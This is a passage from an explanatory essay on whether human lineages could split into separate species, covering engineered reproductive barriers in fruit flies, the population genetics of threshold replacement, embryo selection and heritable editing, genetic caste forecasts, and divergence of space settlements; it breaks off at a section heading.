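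The engineering that isolated his flies also blinded them, and they tolerated warmth badly. None of the strain's own pupae died at 17°C, but 20 out of 100 did at 25°C. He could also remove the reproductive barrier by mating engineered males with females carrying a gene that blocks the lethal mechanism, and 71 hybrids from this cross reached adulthood.

Later teams struggled to make the lethal protein strong enough to kill every hybrid without harming the strain that carried it. In *Rationally-engineered reproductive barriers using CRISPR & CRISPRa*, Waters, Capriotti and colleagues (2018) tested several versions aimed at a single gene. The versions that killed all the hybrids had to be active throughout the body, and flies with two copies of them were not viable, so these versions could not produce a strain that breeds true. Flies with two copies of a milder version were healthy, but it killed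 only about 43 per cent of the hybrids.

Maselko and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by limiting where and when the fly makes the protein. They built 12 strains and crossed each with two wild-type stocks, usually in three repeats with three females and two males. Nine strains produced no adult offspring with at least one of the stocks. The strains the team examined most closely had about as many offspring among themselves as wild-type flies did. In initial tests of one strain, which targeted a gene called *hedgehog*, between 10 and 13 per cent of hybrids survived, and the females were sterile but the males were fertile. Even a few fertile hybrids can carry genes from one population to the other.

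Buchman, Shriner and colleagues (2021), in *Engineered reproductively isolated species drive reversible population replacement*, targeted two or three developmental genes at once to make eight strains, which they called SPECIES. No hybrids survived from crosses with the wild type or with fly stocks from China, the United States, the Netherlands, Australia and Zimbabwe, so the barrier did not depend on one laboratory stock. When the team bred each strain with itself, embryo survival was significantly below the wild type's in only two of the eight. The strains did much worse in competition than these survival rates suggested.

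### Why the rarer strain tends to lose

If all hybrids die, a mating between the two strains produces no surviving offspring. Members of the rarer strain meet the other strain more often, so a larger share of their matings fail. Suppose two equally fit strains mate at random, and one makes up 40 per cent of the population. Pairs within that strain are 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent of all pairs, and pairs within the other are 36 per cent. The remaining 48 per cent are mixed and leave no descendants. In the next generation, the rarer strain's share falls to 16/(16 + 36), or about 31 per cent.

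The general case follows in the same way. Let p be the engineered strain's share of the population, and let w₁ and w₂ be the relative fitness of the engineered strain and the wild type when they mate with their own kind. The engineered strain's share in the next generation is

p′ = w₁p² / [w₁p² + w₂(1 − p)²]

The algebra is simpler with odds. If r = p/(1 − p), then

r′ = (w₁/w₂) × r²

As long as both strains are present, the odds stay the same only when r = w₂/w₁, which corresponds to a share of

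p* = w₂/(w₁ + w₂)

This equilibrium is unstable. Above p*, the engineered strain's odds rise every generation until it takes over, and below p* they fall until the strain is gone.

With a fitness cost of 10 per cent, w₁ is 0.9 and w₂ is 1, so p* is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. A small difference in starting numbers then decides the outcome within a few generations:

| Generation | Share if the strain starts at 55% | Share if it starts at 50% |
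|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 47% |
| 2 | 62% | 42% |
| 3 | 70% | 32% |
| 4 | 84% | 17% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.1% |

A strain that starts out common enough can replace a much fitter one. If a strain has a fifth of the wild type's fitness, the threshold is 83 per cent, so it would still replace the wild type if it started at 85 per cent of the population. A fitter strain may fail to spread if it starts out rare. At 1 per cent of the population, it would need more than 99 times its rival's fitness to increase.

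*Stability Properties of Underdominance in Finite Subdivided Populations* compares this to a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what most others do. The Lotka–Volterra model can also favour whichever population is established first, but in that model the rivals harm each other by using up resources, whereas the flies waste each other's matings, which could happen even if they ate different food.

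Ecologists call such harm reproductive interference, and it also occurs among natural species. Two African ticks, *Amblyomma variegatum* and *A. hebraeum*, sometimes mate with each other by mistake. *Parapatric distribution and sexual competition between two tick species* explains that such errors can greatly increase the chance that the less common species dies out locally. *Positive density dependence acting on mortality can help maintain species-rich communities* reports that both theory and some experiments show that reproductive interference can exclude a species more easily than competition for resources does. It may also explain some older experiments, mentioned in *Reproductive interference and Satyrisation*, in which the species that seemed worse at competing for resources excluded the other.

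### Replacement in the bottle

Buchman and colleagues tested the threshold by putting engineered and wild-type flies together in bottles, 100 flies at a time. They removed the adults after a week, counted the offspring a week later and moved them to a new bottle to start the next generation. They ran 44 such populations for up to 11 generations.

A1, the strain the team studied most, disappeared in all three trials that it started at 50 per cent. It replaced the wild type in two of six trials from 70 per cent, three of four from 80 per cent, and the only one from 90 per cent. By fitting the model to these results, the team estimated that A1 reduced fitness by about 35 per cent and had a threshold of 61 per cent. Only three of the seven other strains replaced the wild type from 90 per cent.

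The results support the existence of a threshold more firmly than its exact value. With a fitness disadvantage of 35 per cent, the model predicts that a strain starting at 70 per cent of the population will reach about 78 per cent in one generation, well above the threshold. Chance in small populations does not easily explain four failures in six trials. A1 may have done worse in some bottles than the fitted disadvantage implies, or the flies may not have mated at random. The 35 per cent estimate also includes anything else that held A1 back when it was mixed with wild-type flies, such as males losing out in courtship. That could be why A1's embryos survived about as well as wild-type ones when the strain bred alone.

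Engineered males sometimes compete successfully with wild-type males for mates. In *Genetically engineered insects with sex-selection and genetic incompatibility enable population suppression*, Upadhyay, Feltman and colleagues (2022) gave each wild-type female a choice between one engineered male and one wild-type male. Of the 26 females that mated, 15 had no surviving offspring, nine had an average of 82, and two had an intermediate number and had probably mated with both males. The females showed no sign of avoiding the engineered male, with whom they could have no surviving offspring.

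### Choosy mates and separate homes

The contest of numbers weakens if animals choose partners of their own kind. Suppose a fraction a of each strain mates only within the strain and the rest mate at random. The threshold becomes

p* = (w₂ − aw₁) / [(1 − a)(w₁ + w₂)]

With random mating, a strain with 10 per cent lower fitness must start with more than 53 per cent of the population to win. That threshold rises to 58 per cent when half of each strain is choosy. When nine-tenths are choosy, it reaches 100 per cent, so the fitter strain can invade even when it is very rare. Mate choice therefore does not protect the weaker strain if both need the same limited resource, because it removes the majority's advantage and differences in fitness then decide the outcome. If the strains depend on different resources, both can persist.

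Choosiness might evolve by itself, since a fly that avoids matings that will fail leaves more offspring. Maselko and colleagues list it as one way a wild population might escape engineered flies. But selection does not always favor choosiness in both sexes. *Reproductive interference and Satyrisation* points out that a male that loses little from a mistaken mating may do better by courting every female than by risking a missed chance with his own kind.

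Distance also protects the rarer strain, because each strain can be the majority somewhere. Buchman and colleagues modelled two populations that exchange 1 per cent of their members in each generation. They started an engineered strain with 10 per cent lower fitness at 60 per cent of one population and left the other entirely wild. The strain nearly took over the first population within seven generations but reached only 0.01 per cent of the second. With migration above 16.6 per cent, the arriving wild-type flies pushed the strain below its threshold, and it vanished from both populations.

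A complete reproductive barrier prevents migration from blending two populations, because migrants leave no hybrid descendants. However long migration continues, it changes only the number of flies on each side. In Wright's island model, by contrast, a few migrants in each generation keep populations genetically alike.

*Reproductive interference hampers species coexistence despite conspecific sperm precedence* models two species that mate with each other by mistake. In the model, one is more likely to drive out the other when their niches largely overlap. Related species may therefore end up living in different places or in different ways, because pairs that overlapped did not persist.

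### What carries over to humans

The fly experiments show that reproductive isolation does not require hundreds of thousands of years of mutation and drift, which removes one reason for thinking that human lineages could not separate soon. Buchman and colleagues used at least three generations of crosses to produce the protective changes, then interbred the protected flies for more than five generations to establish their strains. But even eight human generations, at 29 years each, would take more than 230 years. Fly breeders can also mate siblings and discard failures, which nobody could do with people.

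The method also has not moved easily from flies to vertebrates. In *Identifying Target Genes for Engineered Genetic Incompatibility in Fish*, Feist, Erickson and colleagues (2026) found that some targets that work in yeast and flies did not work in zebrafish. In a cross that brought the lethal components together, 51.5 per cent of the offspring died, compared with 24.5 per cent in wild-type crosses, and the survivors were fertile. The team had not yet made a complete, isolated strain, and estimated that making one could take a decade or more in fish with long generations.

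Failed matings can shrink a rare lineage in any sexual population, including a human one. A new human lineage would begin as a tiny minority. If its members could not have children with other people but still chose partners from the whole population, most of their couples would be childless, and the lineage would shrink even if its members were healthier than anyone else. This counts against the expectation that a lineage gains an advantage over its ancestors by becoming a separate species. For the lineage to survive, its members would need to choose partners from among themselves or live apart before the barrier took effect. Designers could also reopen a barrier, as Moreno did, so an engineered split need not be permanent.

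Random mating is the assumption that fits people worst. Flies in a bottle mate with whichever partners they meet, but people choose theirs, often from their own community, and could check beforehand whether they were compatible. A couple who could not have children together could use a donor or adopt. Each of these choices reduces the wasted matings that give the majority its advantage.

The experimenters also controlled which flies were present and how many. Upadhyay and colleagues added 600 engineered flies a week to cages of wild-type flies for eight weeks, and by about the tenth week their traps caught no wild-type females. The team had designed the engineered strain so that its females died without an antibiotic in their food, and its numbers collapsed once the releases stopped.

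## Genetically edited and selected humans on one planet

Geneticists chose which strains to build and which insects to put in each bottle in the fly experiments, but human parents would decide for themselves which genes to change, whom to have children with and how many to have. The best-known forecast is that humanity would divide into castes and then into species.

### The prediction of genetic castes

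The molecular biologist Lee Silver described this future in his book *Remaking Eden* (1997). In it, wealthy parents buy genetic improvements for their children, who later buy more for their own. Over several centuries, society divides into the "GenRich" and the unmodified "Naturals". The two classes live and study apart, GenRich parents press their children not to dilute their expensive genes by having children with Naturals, and eventually the classes can no longer interbreed. Critics of genetic engineering still associated Silver with the idea in 2006, as GMWatch's *The biotechnology culture clash* shows.

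Others went further and predicted that one group would eliminate the other. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who expected unimproved humans to be unable to compete and to die out or become unimportant. In a speech quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Remembering George Annas (1945-2025)*, the health lawyer George Annas predicted that ordinary people would imprison or kill "posthumans" as a threat, or that posthumans would enslave or slaughter ordinary people as inferiors. *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths*, an essay in the *Emory Law Journal*, bases a similar warning on the Crusades and later wars, in which people killed enemies they had labelled subhuman. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, proposed an international treaty against cloning and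 inheritable alterations.

Silver's prediction requires a barrier to reproduction between the groups. Hawking's requires enhanced people to leave more descendants than others, or to take something that others need in order to have children. Annas's requires only that people believe they belong to different kinds. Kornienko points out that racists have treated human groups as separate subspecies without any genetic basis, so Annas's fear could come true even if Silver is wrong about the biology.

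She doubts that enhanced people would turn on everyone else, because mathematicians and professional basketball players are far above average in some ability and have not formed supremacist movements. But mathematicians and athletes don't inherit their status. Hereditary aristocracies are a closer comparison, and many of them defended their privileges by force.

### What parents can select and edit

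Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos. IVF produces several embryos outside the body, and a laboratory can test a few cells from each before the parents decide which one to use. Clinics have long tested for single-gene diseases this way. By 2025, the American companies Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were also selling polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate the risk of a disease. Some of the companies offered scores for height or intelligence as well.

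The gain from choosing is limited because all the embryos have the same parents. Only about half of the variation in a score lies between siblings, so the expected advantage of the top-scoring embryo over the average one is roughly

gain = iₙ × σ × √(r²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, r² is the share of its variance that the score explains, and iₙ is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. If a score explained 10 per cent of the variance and predicted IQ equally well within families, choosing among five embryos would give an expected gain of 3.9 points, and choosing among ten would give 5.2. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height with the scores then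 available.

Embryo screening changes a population even if every couple has the same number of children. Its effect then appears entirely in the transmission term of the Price equation. But parents who screen can choose only among combinations of the variants they already carry.

Heritable editing could give a child a variant that neither parent has. For every cell to carry the change, it must be made at or before the embryo's earliest stage, which requires IVF. Kornienko considers CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen sequence, still too unsafe for this. A scientist in China has already used it, and the Chinese authorities prosecuted him. The first edited babies were born in 2018.

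Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated in *Heritable polygenic editing* (*Nature*, 2025) that editing a small number of variants at once could in theory greatly reduce the risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and depression. Their method assumes that liability to each disease is normally distributed and that people become ill if their liability is above a threshold. If 10 per cent of people get a disease, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If ten edits each lower liability by a tenth of a standard deviation, the threshold is 2.28 standard deviations above the edited group's mean, and 1.1 per cent of that group become ill.

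The calculation assumes that the edited variants cause the effects attributed to them, that these effects add together, and that the edits do no harm. Genetic studies often identify a stretch of DNA without showing which variant in it is responsible, and one variant can affect several traits. Carmi, Greely and Mitchell (2025) responded in the same journal with *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven*. Visscher and colleagues call the technique speculative but cite predictions that it will be feasible within three decades.

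Despite the dispute, two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans in 2025 to develop heritable editing to prevent disease. Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. Neither company had reported a pregnancy by the end of that year. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

Many countries prohibit heritable editing, but Kornienko overstates the position by describing it as banned worldwide. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counted more than 50 countries whose laws or regulations forbade it. Of these, 29 had ratified the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* notes that this treaty is unusual in human rights law because it concerns the species as well as individuals and society. A wider 2020 survey by Françoise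 Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it.

The United States has no outright federal ban on heritable editing, but since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set conditions for heritable editing, although its health legislation appears to forbid it. Embryo screening is less restricted. American parents can freely buy polygenic scores for their embryos, while British clinics may not use such scores to choose embryos. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some British couples were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for scoring.

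### Genetic distance and barriers to mating

Whether edited people could become a separate species depends on more than the number of genetic changes they carry, but Kornienko starts with that number. Two people differ at about 3 million positions in their DNA, and a modern human differs from a Neanderthal at roughly three times as many. She proposes 6 million differences as a lenient threshold for a new species and argues that enhancement would fall far short of it. Even a thousand edits would be a tiny fraction of that.

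But the number of genetic differences does not determine whether two groups can interbreed. Neanderthals exceeded this threshold and still had fertile children with modern humans, while Moreno's flies became incompatible with ordinary flies after a few genetic changes. Kornienko herself accepts that barriers to reproduction matter more than genetic distance.

Mate preference is one such barrier. *Enhancing the Species* (Gyngell, 2012) describes the philosopher Nicholas Agar's view that radically enhanced people would differ so much from others in interests and behaviour that neither group would see the other as potential partners. Kornienko gives an example of how quickly this can happen. In the Galápagos Islands, finches from another island bred with local birds and produced hybrids with much larger beaks. The hybrids did not attract local mates and bred only with one another, so they were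 isolated within two generations.

She thinks a similar barrier among humans would be incomplete, because some people would marry across the divide unless a totalitarian state prevented them. How much this would matter depends on how many did so and on whether the genes in question had been edited.

### How much intermarriage would prevent a split

Suppose that edited people form a group of 10 million, and that one parent in a thousand comes from outside the group in each generation. For simplicity, treat the whole group as its effective breeding population. Then Nm is 10,000,000 × 0.001, or 10,000 migrants per generation, and Wright's formula gives

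F_ST ≈ 1/(4 × 10,000 + 1) ≈ 0.000025

The F_ST between populations from different continents today is typically around 0.1, about 4,000 times as high. By this measure, the unedited part of the group's genome would be practically indistinguishable from everyone else's.

The result depends as much on the group's size as on intermarriage, because drift is extremely slow among 10 million people. If the group began as a random sample of humanity and then stopped marrying outsiders altogether, its F_ST at neutral sites after 100 generations (nearly 3,000 years) would be only about 100/(2 × 10,000,000), or 0.000005.

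A real elite would not be a random sample of humanity. If its founders came mostly from a few countries, some of its allele frequencies would differ from those of the outside population from the start. When the outside population is much larger, a fraction (1 − m)ᵗ of the initial difference remains after t generations of intermarriage, where m is the fraction of the elite's gene pool that comes from outside each generation.

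| Share of parents from outside | Generations to halve the initial difference | Years, at 29 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 13.5 | 390 |
| 1 in 5 | 3.1 | 90 |

One outside parent in a thousand is therefore enough to prevent drift from separating the group, but not enough to erase an existing difference over a period as long as recorded history. This qualifies the argument in *The Evolutionary Biological Implications of Human Genetic Engineering* (Powell, 2010) that modern travel and communication have left few isolated populations, so the genetic mainstream would reabsorb local pockets of edited people. That would happen within a few centuries if intermarriage were common, but hardly at all if the group were nearly closed. Powell was answering the fear that genetic engineering would make humanity dangerously uniform, not writing about castes, so he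 only had to show that uniform pockets would not last.

#### Edits that parents renew

An edited trait can disappear from a family faster than these figures suggest. If a woman carries ten edits, each on both copies of a different chromosome, and her partner is unedited, their child inherits one copy of every edit. If that child also has children with an unedited partner, each grandchild inherits five of the edits on average and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten.

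Parents could put the missing edits back. Let e be the fraction of missing copies that they restore in each generation, and assume that outsiders never have the edit. The share of the group's gene copies that carry it then settles at

p* = e/(e + m − em)

If one parent in ten comes from outside and parents restore half of the missing copies, p* is 0.5/0.55, or 91 per cent. Intermarriage at that rate would mix the rest of the group's genome with that of the surrounding population within a few centuries, but the edited trait would still distinguish the group. A genetic caste could therefore persist without becoming a species, as long as its members kept paying for the edits and outsiders did not get them.

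#### Incompatibility by design

The group could also make itself unable to interbreed with other people. Kornienko lists several possible methods. Engineers might change the genes that sperm and eggs use to recognise each other, or rearrange large pieces of chromosomes so that a mixed embryo's cells could not divide properly. They might also alter the DNA of mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, so that it did not work with other people's nuclear genes.

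These changes would all restrict the child's choice of partners without benefiting the child. Kornienko expects parents to refuse them and governments to ban them as a form of sterilisation. She concludes that creating a superhuman species would require a totalitarian state with strict control over reproduction.

That conclusion is too strong, because a small community that wanted to be separate could adopt incompatibility voluntarily. Imposing it on millions of unwilling people would take such a state. Some religious communities already marry almost entirely among themselves, and in such a group few matings would be with incompatible outsiders. But this route to a new species depends on a shared wish to separate. Silver's scenario starts with parents who only want advantages for their children and have no obvious reason to choose incompatibility.

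#### Change without a split

A population can also change greatly without dividing. Gyngell counts at least 26 definitions of a species in the scientific literature and compares two. Under the biological definition, a species is a group of organisms that can interbreed. On his reading, today's human species would end when nobody alive could have had children with people like us. Under the evolutionary definition, a lineage remains one species as long as it stays independent of other lineages, however much its members change. If everyone adopted the same edits over many centuries, humanity could become a new biological species without one group displacing another.

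### Ability, wealth and family size

In his prediction, Hawking conflates ability with fitness, but more capable people do not always have more children. Powell observes that richer people tend to have fewer children, so a technology that only the rich could afford would be confined to a group with low fertility. He gives no figures, and the pattern is not universal. Martin Kolk found that, among Swedish men born between 1940 and 1970, those with higher lifetime incomes had more children.

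Direct evidence shows that selection can act against genetic variants associated with a valued achievement. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) reports that, among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, those with more of the variants associated with longer schooling had fewer children. The population's average genetic score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Icelanders nevertheless spent more years in education over the same period because schooling expanded, and the genetic change was far too small to determine that trend.

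An enhanced group with low fertility would shrink unless other people joined it. Suppose 10 million edited people have 1.6 surviving children per couple, so each generation is 0.8 times as large as the last. After ten generations, or about 290 years, only 1.07 million would remain. To stay at 10 million, the group would need 2 million recruits each generation. Editing itself may keep fertility low, since each edited child requires at least one cycle of IVF, which is stressful and often fails.

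An edited group could gain members from unedited couples who bought the same edits for their children. The edits would then spread through purchases, even if the first carriers left few descendants. A count of edited people would not show whether the group had grown this way or through the original members' reproduction.

Displacement would also require the two groups to need the same limited resource. They would compete for jobs, university places and housing in desirable cities, and ordinary people might often lose. But people who lose out on a job can still have children where wages or public support cover a family's needs. Housing is a more plausible limit, because people who cannot afford a home often delay having children. Enhanced workers might also produce more goods and medicine, which would raise the number of people the environment could support. Hawking's second possibility, that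 unimproved humans become unimportant, could therefore come true without them dying out.

In a talk at Oxford, *A Future Without Genetic Engineering*, Powell (2010) argued that people may need genetic editing just to stay as healthy as they are now. Medicine allows people with harmful mutations to survive and have children, which weakens the selection that used to remove those mutations. He expects later generations to depend increasingly on medical technology unless they correct the mutations directly. If parents did so, they would be using directed variation to remove mutations that selection once removed.

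#### Selection for having children

If fertility is partly inherited, people from large families should make up a growing share of each generation. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf et al., 2015) estimated that common genetic variants accounted for about 10 per cent of the differences in how many children women had. Children also learn attitudes to family life from their parents, so the resemblance between generations does not depend on genes alone.

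A rough calculation shows how strong the genetic effect might be. In a population that averages 1.5 children per person with a variance of 1.5, Fisher's theorem would give a rise of 1 child in the next generation if children's fertility matched their parents' exactly. With a heritability of 0.1 in both sexes, the rise is only 0.1. At that rate, fertility would take six generations, or about 174 years, to rise from 1.5 to the 2.1 needed to replace the population. Social change can move fertility much faster. South Korea's total fertility rate fell from about 1.5 children per woman in 2000 to 0.7 in 2023.

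Demographers disagree about whether inherited fertility will eventually reverse population decline. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) added inherited fertility to the model behind the United Nations' forecasts. In the revised model, fertility in countries with low birth rates rose over time instead of settling at a constant level, and the projected world population was larger.

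Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that many children of high-fertility parents do not keep their parents' preferences. If a community averages 2.5 children per woman but only 80 per cent of the children stay and adopt its way of life, it has 2.0 successors per woman and slowly shrinks. They also note that fertility is falling even in communities where it is still high.

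Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, explain how fertility can either recover or stay low. In their model, the tendency of children to resemble their parents pushes fertility upwards over time. But low fertility can persist if culture keeps producing new ways of life that lead to small families, even though selection works against each one. Nobody can forecast how often that will happen, so we cannot confidently predict a recovery from the inheritance of fertility.

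A genetic edit for intelligence would spread through births only if its carriers had more children than other people. A community that wanted large families and passed on that wish would grow faster whether or not it edited its children. If such a community adopted an edit, the edit would spread as the community grew, even if the edit itself had no effect on fertility.

### When parents choose alike

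Parents' choices could make humanity more uniform or more varied. Powell expects little loss of diversity. Any two people share 99.9 per cent of their DNA, and he estimates that about 70 per cent of the remaining variation has no effect on fitness, so parents would have no reason to edit it. People also disagree about beauty, temperament and virtue. Editing would let them act on those disagreements and could produce new combinations of traits. Parents who avoided the popular choice might also benefit if people prefer unusual partners, as many animals do.

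People who look alike can have very different genomes. Powell remarks that everyone in a society could look like Ken or Barbie and still differ genetically as much as people chosen at random from the whole world, since different combinations of genes can produce the same trait. Dog breeding has had the opposite effect, making dogs' bodies far more varied while reducing their total genetic diversity.

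Gyngell accepts that parents have different ideas of a good life but expects them to disagree much less about what makes a good immune system. Some people carry an altered receptor on certain white blood cells that protects them against HIV. A population benefits from the spread of this trait where HIV is common, but where the virus is rare, universal adoption would bring little benefit and might leave everyone vulnerable to a future virus that exploited the altered cells. Each parent would still have a reason to choose the protection. Powell proposes deliberately preserving variety in immune genes, which Gyngell notes could mean limiting parents' choices.

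Cognitive traits might present a similar conflict. Gyngell cites research linking extroversion to happiness, and other research in which people who were worse at ignoring irrelevant information did better on tests of creativity. If parents chose the temperament most likely to make a child happy or successful at school, society might lose kinds of mind that help it solve problems. Too little is known about the genetic influences on these traits to tell whether parents' choices could have this effect.

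Limited genetic knowledge can also make parents choose alike. Gyngell points out that only a few useful variants may be known when editing first becomes available, so parents with different values would choose from the same short list. Embryo scores already have a related problem because researchers developed most of them from people of European ancestry, and the scores predict less accurately for everyone else. Parents who use the same score may therefore benefit differently depending on their ancestry.

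Gyngell and Douglas (2014), in *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, call such conflicts collective action problems, in which each family acts reasonably but the combined result harms society. One of their examples is height. If much of the advantage of being tall comes from being taller than other people, families gain little when all parents add ten centimetres to their children's height, and they still face the downsides. Gyngell and Douglas argue that there is a plausible case for state intervention. Such a rule would limit a trait directly, whatever the trait's effect on how many children people had.

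If editing were cheap, an edit that nearly all parents wanted would spread across classes and make them more alike in that trait. If it stayed expensive, the same preference would make rich and poor less alike. Kornienko expects the cost to fall, as it has for most technologies. If the price fell within twenty years, the first buyers would have a head start of less than one generation, too short to form a hereditary caste. But a gap could last if each improvement were followed by a newer one that only the rich could afford. Inequality already has biological consequences without editing. Kornienko cites a difference of about 12 years in life expectancy between the richest and poorest 1 per cent of Americans.

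Differences in law would have a similar effect if one country allowed an edit and its neighbours did not. Travel would weaken the contrast, as British couples already show by sending embryo data to America. Differences in values may last longer, because a family that rejects an edit on religious grounds will not change its mind when the price falls. Kornienko relies on these differences when she argues that enhanced people would not form a single group. Some parents would want musical talent and others strength or kindness, so the enhanced might differ from one another as much as from everyone else. This variety would make one superior caste less likely, but several smaller communities could still each maintain their own edits.

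Parents could also use editing to keep their descendants from changing. Powell suggests that gene banks could preserve variants that had disappeared from the living population, and that editing could protect valued human traits from further evolution. Families would still differ in how many children they had, so selection would continue, and each new generation of parents would have to reverse its effects.

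## Human settlements separated by space

If human lineages ever separate, space is the most likely place for it to happen. Settlers on another planet would have few outsiders to marry, whereas edited families on Earth would have to turn away most potential partners to stay distinct. The settlers would also start as a small group in an environment unlike any on Earth. In Scientific American's *The Future of Man*, the palaeontologist Peter Ward writes that each new human species of the past arose when a small group lost contact with its relatives for many generations and met conditions that favoured different traits. Modern humans later spread across the Earth without splitting, apparently because distant groups kept just enough contact.

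### Founders and drift

A small founding group carries only a sample of the gene variants in its home population. Suppose a rare variant makes up one in a thousand copies of some gene on Earth. A hundred unrelated settlers carry 200 copies of the gene, so there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them has the variant. If they carry one copy of the variant, its frequency in the settlement is 1 in 200, five times what it was on Earth. Biologists call this the founder effect.

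A rare genetic variant became common on Pingelap, a Pacific atoll, after a typhoon in about 1775 left some 20 survivors. One of them carried the variant, which causes total colour blindness in people with two copies. Today between 4 and 10 per cent of the islanders have the condition, compared with about 1 in 30,000 people elsewhere.

Estimates of how many founders a distant settlement needs vary widely. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage lasting several generations, a number that includes a margin for disasters. Marin and Beluffi (2018) calculated that 98 could be enough for a 6,300-year voyage if strict rules kept close relatives from having children together.

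After the founding, drift continues to remove variation, at the same rate of 1/(2N) per generation as in Wright's island model. With no migration, the share of the founders' variation lost after t generations is therefore

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

| Effective population | Lost after 40 generations | Lost after 400 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |

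Forty generations is a little over 1,000 years, so a settlement of 10,000 people could be completely isolated for that long and still differ very little from its founders through drift alone.

Migration from Earth would probably keep a Martian settlement from becoming genetically isolated. By Wright's formula, ten immigrants per generation would hold F_ST near 0.02 indefinitely, and one ship could carry that many. Imported frozen sperm or embryos would have the same effect. Migration between stars would be much rarer. Even at a quarter of the speed of light, a ship would take 17 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun.

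### Natural and engineered change

Selection could act faster than drift in a strange environment. Scott Solomon, an evolutionary biologist who wrote *Future Humans* (2016), has argued that several features of Mars would change its settlers. Radiation would increase mutation. Gravity there is 38 per cent of Earth's, which might weaken settlers' bones and make childbirth more dangerous. Children who grew up in a sealed settlement with few germs might also lack immunity to diseases from Earth. Settlers would then have a medical reason to avoid visitors, and so to avoid having children with them. This avoidance matters most for separation, because it could stop gene flow even if travel were cheap. But nobody has yet shown that people can carry a pregnancy safely in Martian gravity, and Caesarean sections would weaken the selection that Solomon describes.

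Even strong selection takes a long time in a species with long generations. Suppose a useful variant makes up 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a settlement, and the ratio of that variant to all others rises by 5 per cent each generation. The variant would take 94 generations, or about 2,700 years, to reach 50 per cent. If every parent edited it into their children, it would reach 100 per cent in one generation.

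Settlers would also have local reasons to edit genes, and laws made on Earth might be hard to enforce in their settlements. A Japanese team reported in 2016 that a protein from tardigrades, microscopic animals that tolerate extreme conditions, reduced X-ray damage to cultured human cells by about 40 per cent. Parents on Mars might want that protection for their children much more than parents on Earth would. After a few generations, settlers' bodies could be very different from other people's, even if nearly all their DNA remained the same.

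Gene editing could also keep settlements genetically similar. A genetic sequence can be sent by radio from Earth to Mars in at most about 22 minutes, so settlers could copy an edit made on Earth even though distance would prevent marriages between the two populations. How far edited traits diverged would depend on whether people in both places wanted the same ones.

Distance would also keep settlers from mating with people they could not have children with, a problem that held back rare strains of engineered flies. Settlers could become unable to have children with people on Earth and still have almost as many children.

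### The argument that divergence leads to war

The political scientist Daniel Deudney warned in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space could lead to humanity's destruction. Émile Torres, a philosopher who then wrote as Phil Torres, had made a similar argument in the journal *Futures* and in a 2018 essay for Nautilus. Torres expects natural selection and technology to produce many species with different minds, languages and beliefs. Each would struggle to understand the others' intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious.

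Distrust then creates a security dilemma. One side arms itself for defence, the other sees preparation for an attack and arms in turn, and war becomes more likely even if both want peace. People within a country escape this problem by accepting a government that can enforce the law, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks no government could do this across light-years and that threats of retaliation would also fail. A society might therefore strike first for fear of what another might do later.

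In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher reads this as an argument that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war. Most of the dispute is about the much stronger claim that war is likely.

#### Divergence and distrust

Even Torres's critics expect people in space to diverge. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that technology would also make people on Earth more diverse, and that hostile groups could reach one another much more easily on Earth, so staying on one planet would not remove the danger. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, makes a similar point about implants and nanotechnology, and adds that dangerous research might be safer at distant sites.

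Deudney fears that divergence would make biological weapons more tempting, because a disease that kills only another species would not endanger whoever releases it. Peter McCluskey replies in his review *Dark Skies* (2023) that this danger is not new, since smallpox devastated the peoples of the Americas. He thinks it depends much more on how quickly defences improve than on how far the two sides have diverged. The smallpox example supports him, because Europeans and the peoples of the Americas were the same species but had different histories of exposure. Martian settlers without immunity to Earth's diseases would likewise be vulnerable long before they became a separate species.

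Ćirković also argues that human aggression comes from natural selection, so people who redesigned themselves would no longer be aggressive. Removing aggression would not resolve the security dilemma, which can trap two peaceful societies that are unsure of each other. But the dilemma can also trap members of the same species, as it did the United States and the Soviet Union, and Torres has not shown how much biological divergence would add to ordinary political distrust. Slow communication would certainly add to it, since a reply from a society 20 light-years away would take at least 40 years.

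#### Government across distance

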